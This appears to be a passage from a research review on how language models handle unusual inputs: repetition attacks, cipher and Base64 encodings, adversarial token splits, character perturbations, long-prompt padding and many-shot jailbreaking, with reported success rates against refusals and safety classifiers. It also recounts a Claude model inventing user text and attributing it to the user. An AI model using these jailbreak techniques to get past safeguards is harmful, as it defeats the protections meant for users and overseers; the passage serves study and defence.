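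In three of the four models Wang examined more closely, the repeated words together received more attention as their number grew, from about 11% to 47% in Qwen2.5 1.5B. So the model attended more to the word while becoming less likely to name it. This looks a little like an attention sink, but Wang doesn't claim the mechanism is the same.

### Repetitive outputs

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a model that has written a word several hundred times is in much the same position as one that received those copies from the user. In Wang's results, each copy makes another more likely, which may explain why a model can get stuck in a loop without being asked to repeat anything.

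However, an attacker who wants training data needs the repetition to break down, while one who wants to waste computation (known as an energy-latency attack) needs it to continue.

Such attacks can require very little input. Breitenbach and Wood used an eight-token prompt to make GPT-4 repeat a two-token phrase. It produced over 10,700 tokens in just under ten minutes, more than 1,300 for each token in the prompt. This was a third of the model's limit, so they estimate that the full answer would have taken about half an hour. OpenAI later added a time limit on its servers, and developers can cap the length of each answer.

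A cap on output length doesn't help against the prompts in *RepetitionCurse*, which overload a model while it processes its input. But the cap becomes more important if a developer fixes divergence, because a model that can repeat a word reliably could continue indefinitely.

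## What happens when text is encoded or split unusually?

Re-encoding or re-splitting ordinary text can make it unusual input for a model. Re-encoding changes the characters, for example by writing a message in Base64. Re-splitting keeps every character but cuts the text into different tokens. Models can often understand both kinds of input, but they sometimes comply with requests in these forms that they would refuse in ordinary text.

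### One sentence in three forms

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested models on ciphers with harmless samples such as "The sun rises in the east." A typical tokenizer splits this sentence into seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop.

| Form | Text | Typical split | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The sun rises in the east. | The · sun · rises · in · the · east · . | 7 |
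| Look-alike letters | Thе sun risеs in thе еаst. | Th · е · sun · ris · е · s · in · th · е · е · а · st · . | 13 |
| Base64 | VGhlIHN1biByaXNlcyBpbiB0aGUgZWFzdC4= | VG · hl · IH · N · 1 · bi · By · aX · Nl · cy · Bp · bi · B · 0 · aG · Ug · ZW · Fz · dC · 4 · = | 21 |

The last two splits are illustrations, and the exact counts depend on the tokenizer. In the second row, every "e" and "a" is a Cyrillic letter that looks the same on screen. The vocabulary has no tokens that mix the two alphabets, so four of the six words are split into smaller pieces. An invisible character inside a word, such as a zero-width space, has a similar effect. The Base64 count assumes that the tokenizer separates digits from letters, as many do, and has a token for each pair of letters.

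Simple ciphers replace each letter with another. A Caesar cipher with a shift of three turns "The sun rises in the east." into "Wkh vxq ulvhv lq wkh hdvw.", and ROT13 is the same cipher with a shift of 13. Both keep the sentence's length but remove its familiar words. Bacon's cipher writes each letter as a group of five characters, using only two different symbols, so the sentence's 20 letters become 100. Maskey and colleagues report that Bacon's cipher multiplies the number of tokens by 7.93.

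Re-splitting changes none of the characters. The word "east" might reach the model as "ea" and "st", or as four single letters.

### Unreadable, refused or answered

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where safety training fails to generalize to inputs the model can otherwise handle. A model given a harmful request in an unusual encoding may therefore be unable to read it, read it and refuse, or read it and answer.

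Wei and colleagues saw all three when they tested 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They labelled the replies by hand and counted a reply as unclear if the model misinterpreted the request or went off topic.

| Model | Form of the request | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain English | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
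| GPT-4 | Plain English | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain English | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Claude v1.3 | ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read Base64. GPT-4 could, and it usually refused the requests. It answered five of the 32 in Base64 and one in plain English, a small difference on a small sample. A stronger variant of the attack got answers to 34% of the requests from GPT-4 and 38% from Claude, but it changed more than the encoding, so those results can't be attributed to the encoding alone.

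GPT-4 gave a clear reply to only 12 of the requests written in ROT13, and it answered five of those instead of refusing. It seems to have refused less reliably when it could barely read the text, though 12 replies are too few to be sure.

Wei and colleagues propose that large models learn Base64 during pretraining, while safety training probably contains no harmful requests in that form. This explanation is plausible, since filters for code datasets let short Base64 strings through. But OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published their training data, so they could support it only indirectly. The explanation also has to account for GPT-4 refusing most of the Base64 requests. Either OpenAI had included some encoded examples, or refusals learned in plain English partly carried over to Base64.

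Safety training can also generalize too broadly. Maskey and colleagues asked models only to decode messages, not to act on them. With a Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts perfectly but only 64% of harmful instructions. Its average BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences match the original, fell by about as much, from 1.00 to 0.65. This suggests that the model either decoded a text almost perfectly or didn't decode it at all, as we would expect if it was refusing.

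With Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, the share of perfect decodings fell from 90% to 58%, but the BLEU score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. So many of the failures were probably small spelling mistakes rather than refusals.

### When a model learns to read a new encoding

A model that can't decode a harmful request can't answer it, so poor reading is an accidental safeguard. This safeguard disappears once a more capable model can read the encoding. Whether that model refuses then depends on whether its safety training carries over to encoded requests, which isn't guaranteed.

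GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differ in this way on Base64. Wei and colleagues predicted that a later model might do the same with ROT13. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that several newer models can follow simple letter ciphers that older models answered with gibberish, and that the newer models' safeguards are weaker when these ciphers are used.

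The same reasoning applies to separate programs that screen requests. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

The models that Maskey and colleagues tested still varied widely in reading ability. Each score below is the mean of three measures of how closely the decoded text matched the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

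| Model | Caesar | Atbash | Morse code | Bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The evidence from Maskey and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that models can decode only ciphers that occur in pretraining data. They didn't search the training data, and Bacon's cipher makes the text nearly eight times longer in tokens, which could cause the failures by itself. Rivasseau's results also count against the conclusion, since some of the ciphers in that work used arbitrary letter substitutions.

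When a small model can't decode a harmful request, the attack's failure is no evidence of good safety training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests in Base64, in ROT13 and with all the vowels removed. ROT13 never succeeded, and Base64 succeeded at most 1.5% of the time. Removing the vowels succeeded 3.5% of the time on average and at most 9%, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, probably because small models can still read text without vowels. None of the models tested for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either.

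Results also depend on how success is measured. *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports a 1.5% success rate for Base64 on Qwen2.5 14B. In *Distinct Mechanism*, 20.9% of the same model's replies scored above 0.3 on a scale of harmfulness. The two tests used different cut-offs and probably different requests, so the figures aren't comparable.

The strongest recent models seem to resist re-encoding much better than GPT-4 did. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.2% of attempts had a confirmed success in campaigns of 50,000 obfuscated requests. It concludes that obfuscation alone is "no longer a viable attack" on frontier models. Attacks that reframed the request and adapted to the model's replies did better, and one succeeded about 5% of the time against Fable 5.

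These results are hard to reconcile with Rivasseau's, but the two studies tested different models and methods, and a long series of automated attempts may miss a weakness that a person would find. Success rates can also be low because a model refuses everything in an unfamiliar encoding, so *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) measures the harm gap, the difference in refusal rates between harmful requests and matched harmless ones.

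### Random changes to a few characters

An attacker doesn't need an encoding. Vega and colleagues tested whether random character changes weaken refusals in 17 models, using 450 harmful prompts from 45 categories. They made 25 altered copies of each prompt and compared six kinds of change. Three inserted a string of random characters at the start, at the end or at a random point. The other three replaced, added or deleted individual characters throughout the text. The number of characters changed was 5% of the prompt's length, or 10 characters for a 200-character prompt.

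These changes raised the success rate in the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families, with maximum gains of 11 to 21 percentage points depending on the model. Changing individual characters worked better than inserting strings, sometimes by a factor of two or more. GPT-4o was more resistant. It complied with 34.9% of the unaltered prompts (the collection includes many that models don't treat as harmful). Random deletions raised this by 9.3 points, and the other changes raised it by 2.7 to 5.3.

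Much of the gain may come from having 25 attempts. Vega and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so an unaltered prompt had only one chance to succeed. Their judge, another language model, sometimes mistook a refusal for an answer, so they required more than one apparent success for some kinds of change. For random deletions, they required at least two out of 25. If each altered copy independently had a 4% chance of being answered, the attacker would reach that threshold 26% of the time.

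Vega and colleagues also tried higher temperatures, at which the same prompt can receive 25 different replies. Adding random changes then tended to lower the success rate, though deletions still helped against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. The effect therefore seems real for some models, but the headline figures exaggerate it.

Vega and colleagues suggest that re-encoding a request matters because it also changes how the request is split into tokens. Deleting a letter from a common word usually breaks it into several tokens, while adding a random string to the end of a request leaves the request's own tokens mostly intact. A damaged request may therefore remain readable but look unlike the examples in safety training. They didn't test this explanation directly.

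More recent studies suggest that small changes still matter, though none seems to repeat this test on the leading models. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of harmful prompts altered in structured ways, without random characters. Still, about a third of the original prompts had at least one altered version that got through, which matters more to an attacker who can keep trying. The changes turned over 20% of refusals into answers for text such as ransomware notes, but none for executable malware.

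Typing errors also reduce accuracy on harmless tasks. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing lower the accuracy of even the largest models tested by several percentage points, and that Claude Opus 4.5 was affected about as much as open-weight models. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't fully compensate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), such reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 school mathematics problems from 42% to 90%, but swapping letters in the questions lowered the score to 70%.

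### How many ways can a text be split?

A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either is or isn't a token boundary, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the string into tokens. For "cat" the limit is four: "cat", "c" + "at", "ca" + "t", and "c" + "a" + "t". For 20 characters it is 2¹⁹, or 524,288. The actual number is usually smaller because each piece has to be in the vocabulary.

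The number of ways to split a sentence can depend heavily on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, counted the possible splits of sentences in several Indian languages. An average Bengali sentence has about 10⁶⁴ splits with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 but only about 3,400 with that of Qwen3. Qwen3's tokenizer already breaks Bengali into nearly single characters, so few other splits are possible.

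Only one of these splits is the canonical tokenization, and a model trained in the usual way almost never processes the others. The other splits are therefore a good test of whether models fail on inputs missing from training.

### How much performance survives?

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) tested three models on 20 English benchmarks with the text split in unusual ways. In one version the text was split at random into finer pieces than the canonical split, and in the other it was split into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each model kept.

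| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen did surprisingly well for a model that had never been trained on text in this form. On school mathematics problems, for example, its score fell only from 87.3% to 78.8% when the questions were given letter by letter. The models with the best normal scores also lost the least.

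The percentages overstate how much ability the weaker models kept, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On a set of difficult science questions, most of which have four options, OLMo 2's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. Guessing would score about 25%, so although OLMo 2 kept 42% of its original score, it had lost most of its ability to answer.

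Some tasks even become easier. Zheng and colleagues found four on which Llama 3.1 8B does better with an unusual split:

| Task | Canonical split | Unusual split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Writing words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing a description of some code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first three used single characters, which give the model more direct access to spelling. For arithmetic, the digits were grouped differently. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which is where a person would put the commas. Each group then has a fixed place value, such as thousands or millions, however long the number is.

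### Where the robustness comes from

Models that have had only pretraining behave very differently. When Zheng and colleagues gave them instructions split into single characters, the models wrote text full of errors such as "haviin" and "hoome". At most 32% of their words were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Yet their replies sometimes fitted the question, so the models had understood at least part of it.

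Zheng and colleagues then tested understanding separately by giving Llama 3.1 8B unusually split words and asking it to repeat them, correcting any typing errors. The pretrained model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. They also showed each model a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word in an unusual split, and asked which was misspelled. The models scored 48.2% and 55.8% respectively, close to guessing.

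Pretrained and instruction-trained models both recognise the words but can't tell an odd split from a misspelling. A pretrained model continues text in the same style, so it adds misspellings of its own. An instruction-trained model has learned to reply fluently however badly the user writes.

To find out which part of instruction training matters, Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model in several ways, none of which included unusual splits. After normal instruction training, 79% of the model's words were on the list. When they removed the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, this fell to 7%. Simple "question" and "answer" labels worked about as well as the usual markers. But when they kept the markers and trained the model to continue a passage instead of answering an instruction, the figure was only 18%. The model seems to need both a clear boundary between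 turns and practice at answering instructions.

### Other languages

Models may handle unusual splits better in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages and found that random splits reduced scores by an average of 23.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting text into single characters reduced scores by 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Llama's scores fell about twice as much with both kinds of split as they did in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, though the tasks were different.

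English was among the most stable languages. Qwen3 stayed close to its normal accuracy in English even with very fine splits, but its accuracy fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Larger models did slightly better. On reading-comprehension questions, the loss from random splits was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

Finer splits also make the input longer, which could cause errors by itself, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test using only splits of nearly the same length as the canonical one. With splits up to 5% longer, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. The average drop across the 24 languages in this test was 2.8 percentage points, so the position of the boundaries matters, at least outside English. It is unclear how much of the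 larger losses comes from length, because splits of nearly the same length may also move fewer boundaries.

Ghosh and Jyothi link sensitivity to alternative splits with how finely the tokenizer normally splits a language, but they caution that they can't separate this from other causes, such as how much pretraining text was in that language. The link also can't hold for languages already split so finely that the alternatives hardly differ. Qwen3's tokenizer splits nine languages this finely, so they left those out of the main comparison.

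### Refusals under unusual splits

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, tested whether unusual token splits weaken a model's refusals more than its understanding. They used small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 (1 to 7 billion parameters) and kept the wording of each harmful request the same. An automatic judge scored replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and relevant answer.

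With canonical splits, the average score on one set of requests was about 0.02 in all three models. With splits chosen to weaken refusals, it rose to 0.28 in Llama 3, 0.15 in Gemma 2 and 0.21 in OLMo 2. Meta's Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, missed 3% of these requests with canonical splits and 16% with the altered splits.

These figures come from a search that used the model's own probabilities, so the splits weren't easy to generate in the sense of following a short rule. Geh and colleagues also tried random splits, which are easy to generate, and found that those far from the canonical split tended to weaken refusals too. However, they tested this on only one request.

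Compared with Zheng and colleagues' results, this is another case of mismatched generalization. Instruction training and safety training both use canonical splits, but the habit of answering fluently carries over to other splits better than the habit of refusing does. Geh and colleagues suggest that pretraining is large enough for models to learn a text's meaning across many possible splits, while safety training is too small to do the same for refusals. Their experiments show that refusals weaken but don't test this explanation. They propose including safety in pretraining.

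### Who controls the splits?

Most users of a commercial chatbot can't choose how their text is split, because the provider's tokenizer always splits it in the canonical way. Choosing a split requires either a model with public weights or a service that accepts token numbers instead of text. Someone who runs an open model can also retrain it to stop refusing, so unusual splits don't add much to what that person can already do. They add more for someone using a service that accepts token numbers, because that person can't change the model.

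Users who can only send text can still move the token boundaries, but they have to change the characters to do so, for example with a typing error, an extra space or a look-alike letter.

Unusual splits can also arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes remove tokens from a trained model's vocabulary to save memory, or replace the tokenizer to suit another language. The model then receives familiar text split in ways it isn't used to. Training on varied splits can reduce the resulting errors.

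### Does absence from training imply failure?

A canonical tokenizer almost never produces unusual splits, so they are almost absent from training text. Qwen2.5 still keeps over 90% of its performance when its input is split this way.

Tang and colleagues provide an even stronger example with GlitchPatch, which replaces glitch tokens with normal ones. The model may have seen the glitch token in training, if only rarely, but the tokenizer would normally never produce the replacement for that string, so the replacement sequence was absent from training. Yet most of the replacements work, and in ordinary text they make the words that follow 3.8% more predictable on average than the glitch tokens do.

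The claim can still hold if inputs similar to training text count as present in it. Single letters, short fragments and misspellings are common in training, and models appear to treat an odd split as a kind of misspelling, so unusual splits would not count as absent. But this makes the claim hard to test, since it is often unclear whether an input is similar enough until someone has tried it.

A more useful question may be whether the model has learned the individual pieces and a rule for combining them. With an under-trained token, the model hasn't learned the piece itself. When text is split into single letters, a strong model knows both the letters and how to combine them, at least in English. Base64 is made of familiar characters, but GPT-3.5 Turbo hadn't learned how to decode them. Stronger models fail on Bacon's cipher, even though it uses only two simple symbols.

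Refusals need separate evidence, because a model can understand an input and still fail to refuse it. A model may also refuse encoded requests even if its safety training contained no examples of that encoding. Wei and colleagues suppose that GPT-4's safety training contained no Base64, yet the model refused 26 of their 32 encoded requests.

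## What happens when an input is extremely long or nearly empty?

Length alone can make an input unusual, even if every word in it is ordinary. When an input is very long, the model makes more mistakes, follows instructions and refuses requests less reliably, and uses more computation. A nearly empty input can cause a chat model to write the user's side of the conversation instead of replying.

### Why large distances get little training

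Attention compares a list of numbers from the current token, called a query, with a list from each earlier token, called a key. Many open models, including Llama and Qwen, add word order to this comparison with rotary position embedding, which splits each list into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. If a pair rotates 5 degrees per position, it turns 500 degrees at position 100 and 550 degrees at position 110. The difference is 50 degrees, the same as between positions 1 and 11. The position information in the comparison depends only on this difference, so the model has to learn what each distance between tokens means.

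A document of L tokens contains L − d pairs of tokens d positions apart. A 4,096-token document has 4,086 pairs at distance 10 but only 96 at distance 4,000. Short documents increase the imbalance. Nine documents of 500 tokens add 4,410 pairs at distance 10 and none at distance 4,000, which raises the ratio from about 43:1 to about 88:1.

An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted the distances between pairs of tokens in SlimPajama, a public training corpus, using windows of 2,048 tokens. Less than 20% of the distances were 1,024 or more, and less than 5% were 1,536 or more. Even if every document had filled the window, the shares would have been only 25% and 6%, so most of the imbalance would remain in a corpus of long documents.

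Rare distances contribute very little to the training loss, so training hardly adjusts the model for them, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues. This loosely resembles the problem with under-trained tokens. However, a rare token has its own embedding, which can stay untrained, while all distances share the same rotation rule, so a model might apply what it learns about one distance to similar ones.

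### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still passes a chosen test. To see how this length depends on training, An and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, with context windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened the text in steps of 128 tokens until the model found fewer than two of them.

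The model with the longer window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion to get there. But when each model reached an effective length of 1,280 tokens, it had processed about 100 billion pairs of tokens that far apart. This suggests that the amount of training at a given distance matters more than window size, though two small models are limited evidence.

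An and colleagues also changed the distances inside finished models, which is a more direct test. Suppose a model has a window of nine tokens and has had little practice with distances 6, 7 and 8. From the last token, the distances to all nine tokens are normally

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

The method, called STRING, drops the three largest and reuses smaller ones:

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0

It then adds a small constant to the first six, so that the model doesn't mistake distant tokens for its nearest neighbours. Across seven open models, this raised the average score on the hidden-number test by 18 points without any training. The weights stayed the same, so unfamiliar distances must have caused at least some of the failures. (GlitchPatch does much the same with tokens.)

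At the time, models' effective input lengths were much shorter than their advertised ones. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, accepted 128,000 tokens, but its effective length on RULER, a standard set of long-input tests, was only 64,000. Training on longer windows is a limited remedy. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that longer training windows improved next-token prediction at first, but made it worse once the window was roughly 10 to 100 times longer than the average test text.

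### Accuracy at a million tokens

Many leading models now accept about a million tokens. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. They averaged each model's scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and over the full range, where lengths above 512,000 carry about half the weight. The full-range score was 24.3% lower on average. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7.

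The losses also differed between tasks. GPT-5.2's average score for retrieving items from a text fell from 88 to 47, while its average for learning a task from examples in the prompt was still 98 over the full range. Most models' scores on code fell relatively little.

Some models' scores dropped suddenly. GLM-4.7's score, for example, fell from 30 at 128,000 tokens to 7 at 256,000. However, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that exceeded a model's limit, so a drop like this may partly reflect missing text.

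Newer models do much better at retrieval. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for a test of telling apart eight related items in a long text. The AI reference site Agentpedia gives Anthropic's results for a test of following links through a network written out as a list.

| Model | Task | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retrieving items | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
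| GPT-6 Astra | Retrieving items | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Following links | 85.9 (256,000 tokens) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Following links | 91.1 (256,000 tokens) | 79.4 (1 million) |

GPT-6 Astra has almost closed the gap on the retrieval test, but this doesn't show that it can reason equally well over a million tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that retrieval and reasoning can fail at different lengths.

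Users may notice the errors with inputs much shorter than a million tokens. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model showed no loss. Models also became more likely to invent answers about things that weren't in the documents. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

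Under-trained distances are probably only part of the explanation, because a longer document also contains more passages that the model can confuse with the right one. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens but made them harder in other ways, and leading models' scores fell sharply.

### Padding a request

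To isolate the effect of length on refusals, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) kept each request the same and changed only the text around it. The requests came from AgentHarm, a set of tasks in which a model uses simulated tools such as a search engine. The researchers chose the simplest version of each task, which all four of their models could complete without padding, and added up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated or distracting text.

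When random tokens followed the request, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but it's unclear how far because the paper's abstract gives 10% at the longest padding, while its results section describes a fall by half.

Neither change is good evidence about safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals. Grok refused less often, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero, so it couldn't do what the user asked either.

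DeepSeek-V3.1 is a more worrying case, though the effect was small. It lost only about 10 points on harmless tasks. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less and completed more of the harmful tasks. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost accuracy more slowly when the padding came before the request, which kept the request close to where the model starts its answer. When the padding comes after the request, the model has to use instructions from much further back. This fits the explanation that models are under-trained on long distances, although Hadeliya and colleagues didn't test this.

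Rarity is a weaker predictor of how different kinds of padding affect a model. Random tokens are much rarer in training than readable text, and they hurt GPT-4.1-nano's performance more than fiction or Wikipedia articles did. But readable descriptions of other tasks hurt it most, probably because the model confused them with its own task.

Instructions can also disappear from a long session altogether. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, many systems replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found that summaries sometimes drop a user's side constraints, and that they keep more of them when the input is shorter. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes and search the earlier text, which should reduce the loss.

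### Many examples in one prompt

A long prompt also has room for hundreds of examples of behaviour that developers have trained the model to avoid. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the effect of such examples follows a power law. If p is the probability that a model gives to a harmful reply after n examples, then

−ln p = C × n^(−α)

where C and α are constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 16 and α is 0.5. The probability is then 0.03% after 4 examples, 2% after 16, 14% after 64 and 37% after 256. A model can therefore seem safe in a test with a few examples and fail with a few hundred, even though nothing changes abruptly in between. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of relationship in Llama 3.1 8B.

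Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that models also get better at harmless tasks as the prompt contains more examples of them. The attack exploits this ability. Unlike padding, which works when a model uses distant text badly, it depends on the model using a long text well, so better training on long inputs could make the attack stronger. Anthropic also found that larger models often needed fewer examples.

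Training a model to refuse such prompts only delayed the effect, as a larger C with the same α would in the formula. If α is 0.5, doubling C means an attacker needs four times as many examples, which a long enough window can hold. Checking and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

### The cost of length

Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so n tokens need about n²/2 comparisons. An input of 8,000 tokens needs about 32 million. An input of a million tokens is 125 times longer but needs about 500 billion, more than 15,000 times as many.

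Developers have considerably reduced the memory and time that long inputs require. three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) estimates that, excluding the model's weights, processing a million tokens took over 130 terabytes of memory in 2022 and takes 890 megabytes in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Some newer models also skip most of the comparisons between tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the company's model starts its answer after 10.3 seconds for a million tokens and after 45 seconds for four million. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the input, whereas it would be about 16 times as long if the quadratic part of the computation dominated.

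Long inputs are still expensive to process with many models. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times more to serve with a 256,000-token window than with a 16,000-token one, depending on the model.

An attacker can make someone else pay for a very long input. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so filling a million-token window through its paid interface costs roughly $10. But if an application automatically reads the text from a web page or file, the application's owner pays. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Google and OpenAI charged more above 200,000 and 272,000 tokens, respectively, for their latest models, while Anthropic had dropped its surcharge.

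### Prompts with almost nothing in them

Messages that give the model nothing to answer are unusual, but short messages aren't necessarily rare, since many conversations start with a greeting.

In a chat system, special markers show where the user's message starts and ends and where the model's reply begins. The model still predicts the next token, as it did in pretraining. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave chat models only the markers that come before a user's message. The most likely continuation is a user's request, so the models generated one. The researchers then gave each request back to the model in the normal format and recorded its answer.

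They collected 4 million requests and answers from two Llama 3 models in this way. Over half of the requests in the larger model's set asked for information, and a safety classifier flagged less than 1% of either set as potentially harmful. Some models trained on this data performed about as well as Meta's own chat model on certain tasks.

It's less clear where the models learned to write requests. In post-training, developers often exclude the user's text from the loss, so the model is trained only on the replies, yet the method also works on these models. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models still learn what typical requests look like. Pretraining could also contribute, because web text contains many questions and conversations.

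An ordinary user usually can't reproduce this experiment by sending an empty message. The chat system adds the markers that end the user's turn and start the reply, which cue the model to answer. Xu and colleagues left these markers out, which requires control over the model's raw input.

In a July 2026 post called *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a user described a similar effect in ordinary chats with Claude Opus 5. The user sent a message of a few words that referred to text below it but included no such text. Claude then wrote the missing text itself, often in the style of a user, and later attributed it to the user when asked.

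The user thinks Claude acted like a pretrained model and continued an incomplete prompt. This is one person's observation, and others had mixed results when they tried to repeat it. One commenter succeeded about 70% of the time with a modified prompt. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the developer interface. Many of the published outputs were conversations about mental illness or AI safety, so one commenter suspected that they came from safety training. However, people may have just posted the strangest examples.

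Some of Claude's outputs also looked more like an assistant's writing than a pretrained model's. Claude may instead have confused its own role with the user's, or tried to help by supplying what was missing, though trying to help wouldn't explain why it attributed the text to the user.

Tang and colleagues cite this post as evidence that glitch tokens persist, but the description doesn't fit one. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that the model misreads or can't reproduce. This message consisted of common words and punctuation, and Claude seems to have understood them, since it wrote a story or a proof when the user mentioned one. It appears to have continued the message when it should have replied. The exact punctuation did affect how often the trick worked, but small changes in wording also affect how models respond to ordinary prompts.

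## How can such inputs be listed systematically?

A tester can try every token in a vocabulary but not every string of tokens, because the number of possible strings is unlimited. Even testing repetitions of single tokens is expensive. Repeating each of Llama 3's 128,256 tokens once, twice, four times and so on up to 32,768 times makes about two million prompts containing 8.4 billion tokens, which would cost $84,000 at GPT-6 Astra's input price. That list would still omit every string that combines different tokens, and there are over 16 billion two-token sequences alone.

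A practical list has to leave out almost all possible inputs, and choosing which to keep is difficult. Testers can order inputs by the length of the program that prints them, build them from a fixed set of parts, choose tests that cover every pair of settings, or use the model's internal activity to guide the search.

### Enumerating short programs

The definition of these inputs suggests a direct method, which is to run all programs in order of length and keep the outputs that are rare in a corpus. The theory goes back to the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting each string by the programs that print it. In Solomonoff's prior, a string x has the weight

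M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the weight and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short programs contribute most of the weight.

Nobody can compute this weight exactly. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A short program that hasn't printed x after a billion steps may still print it later.

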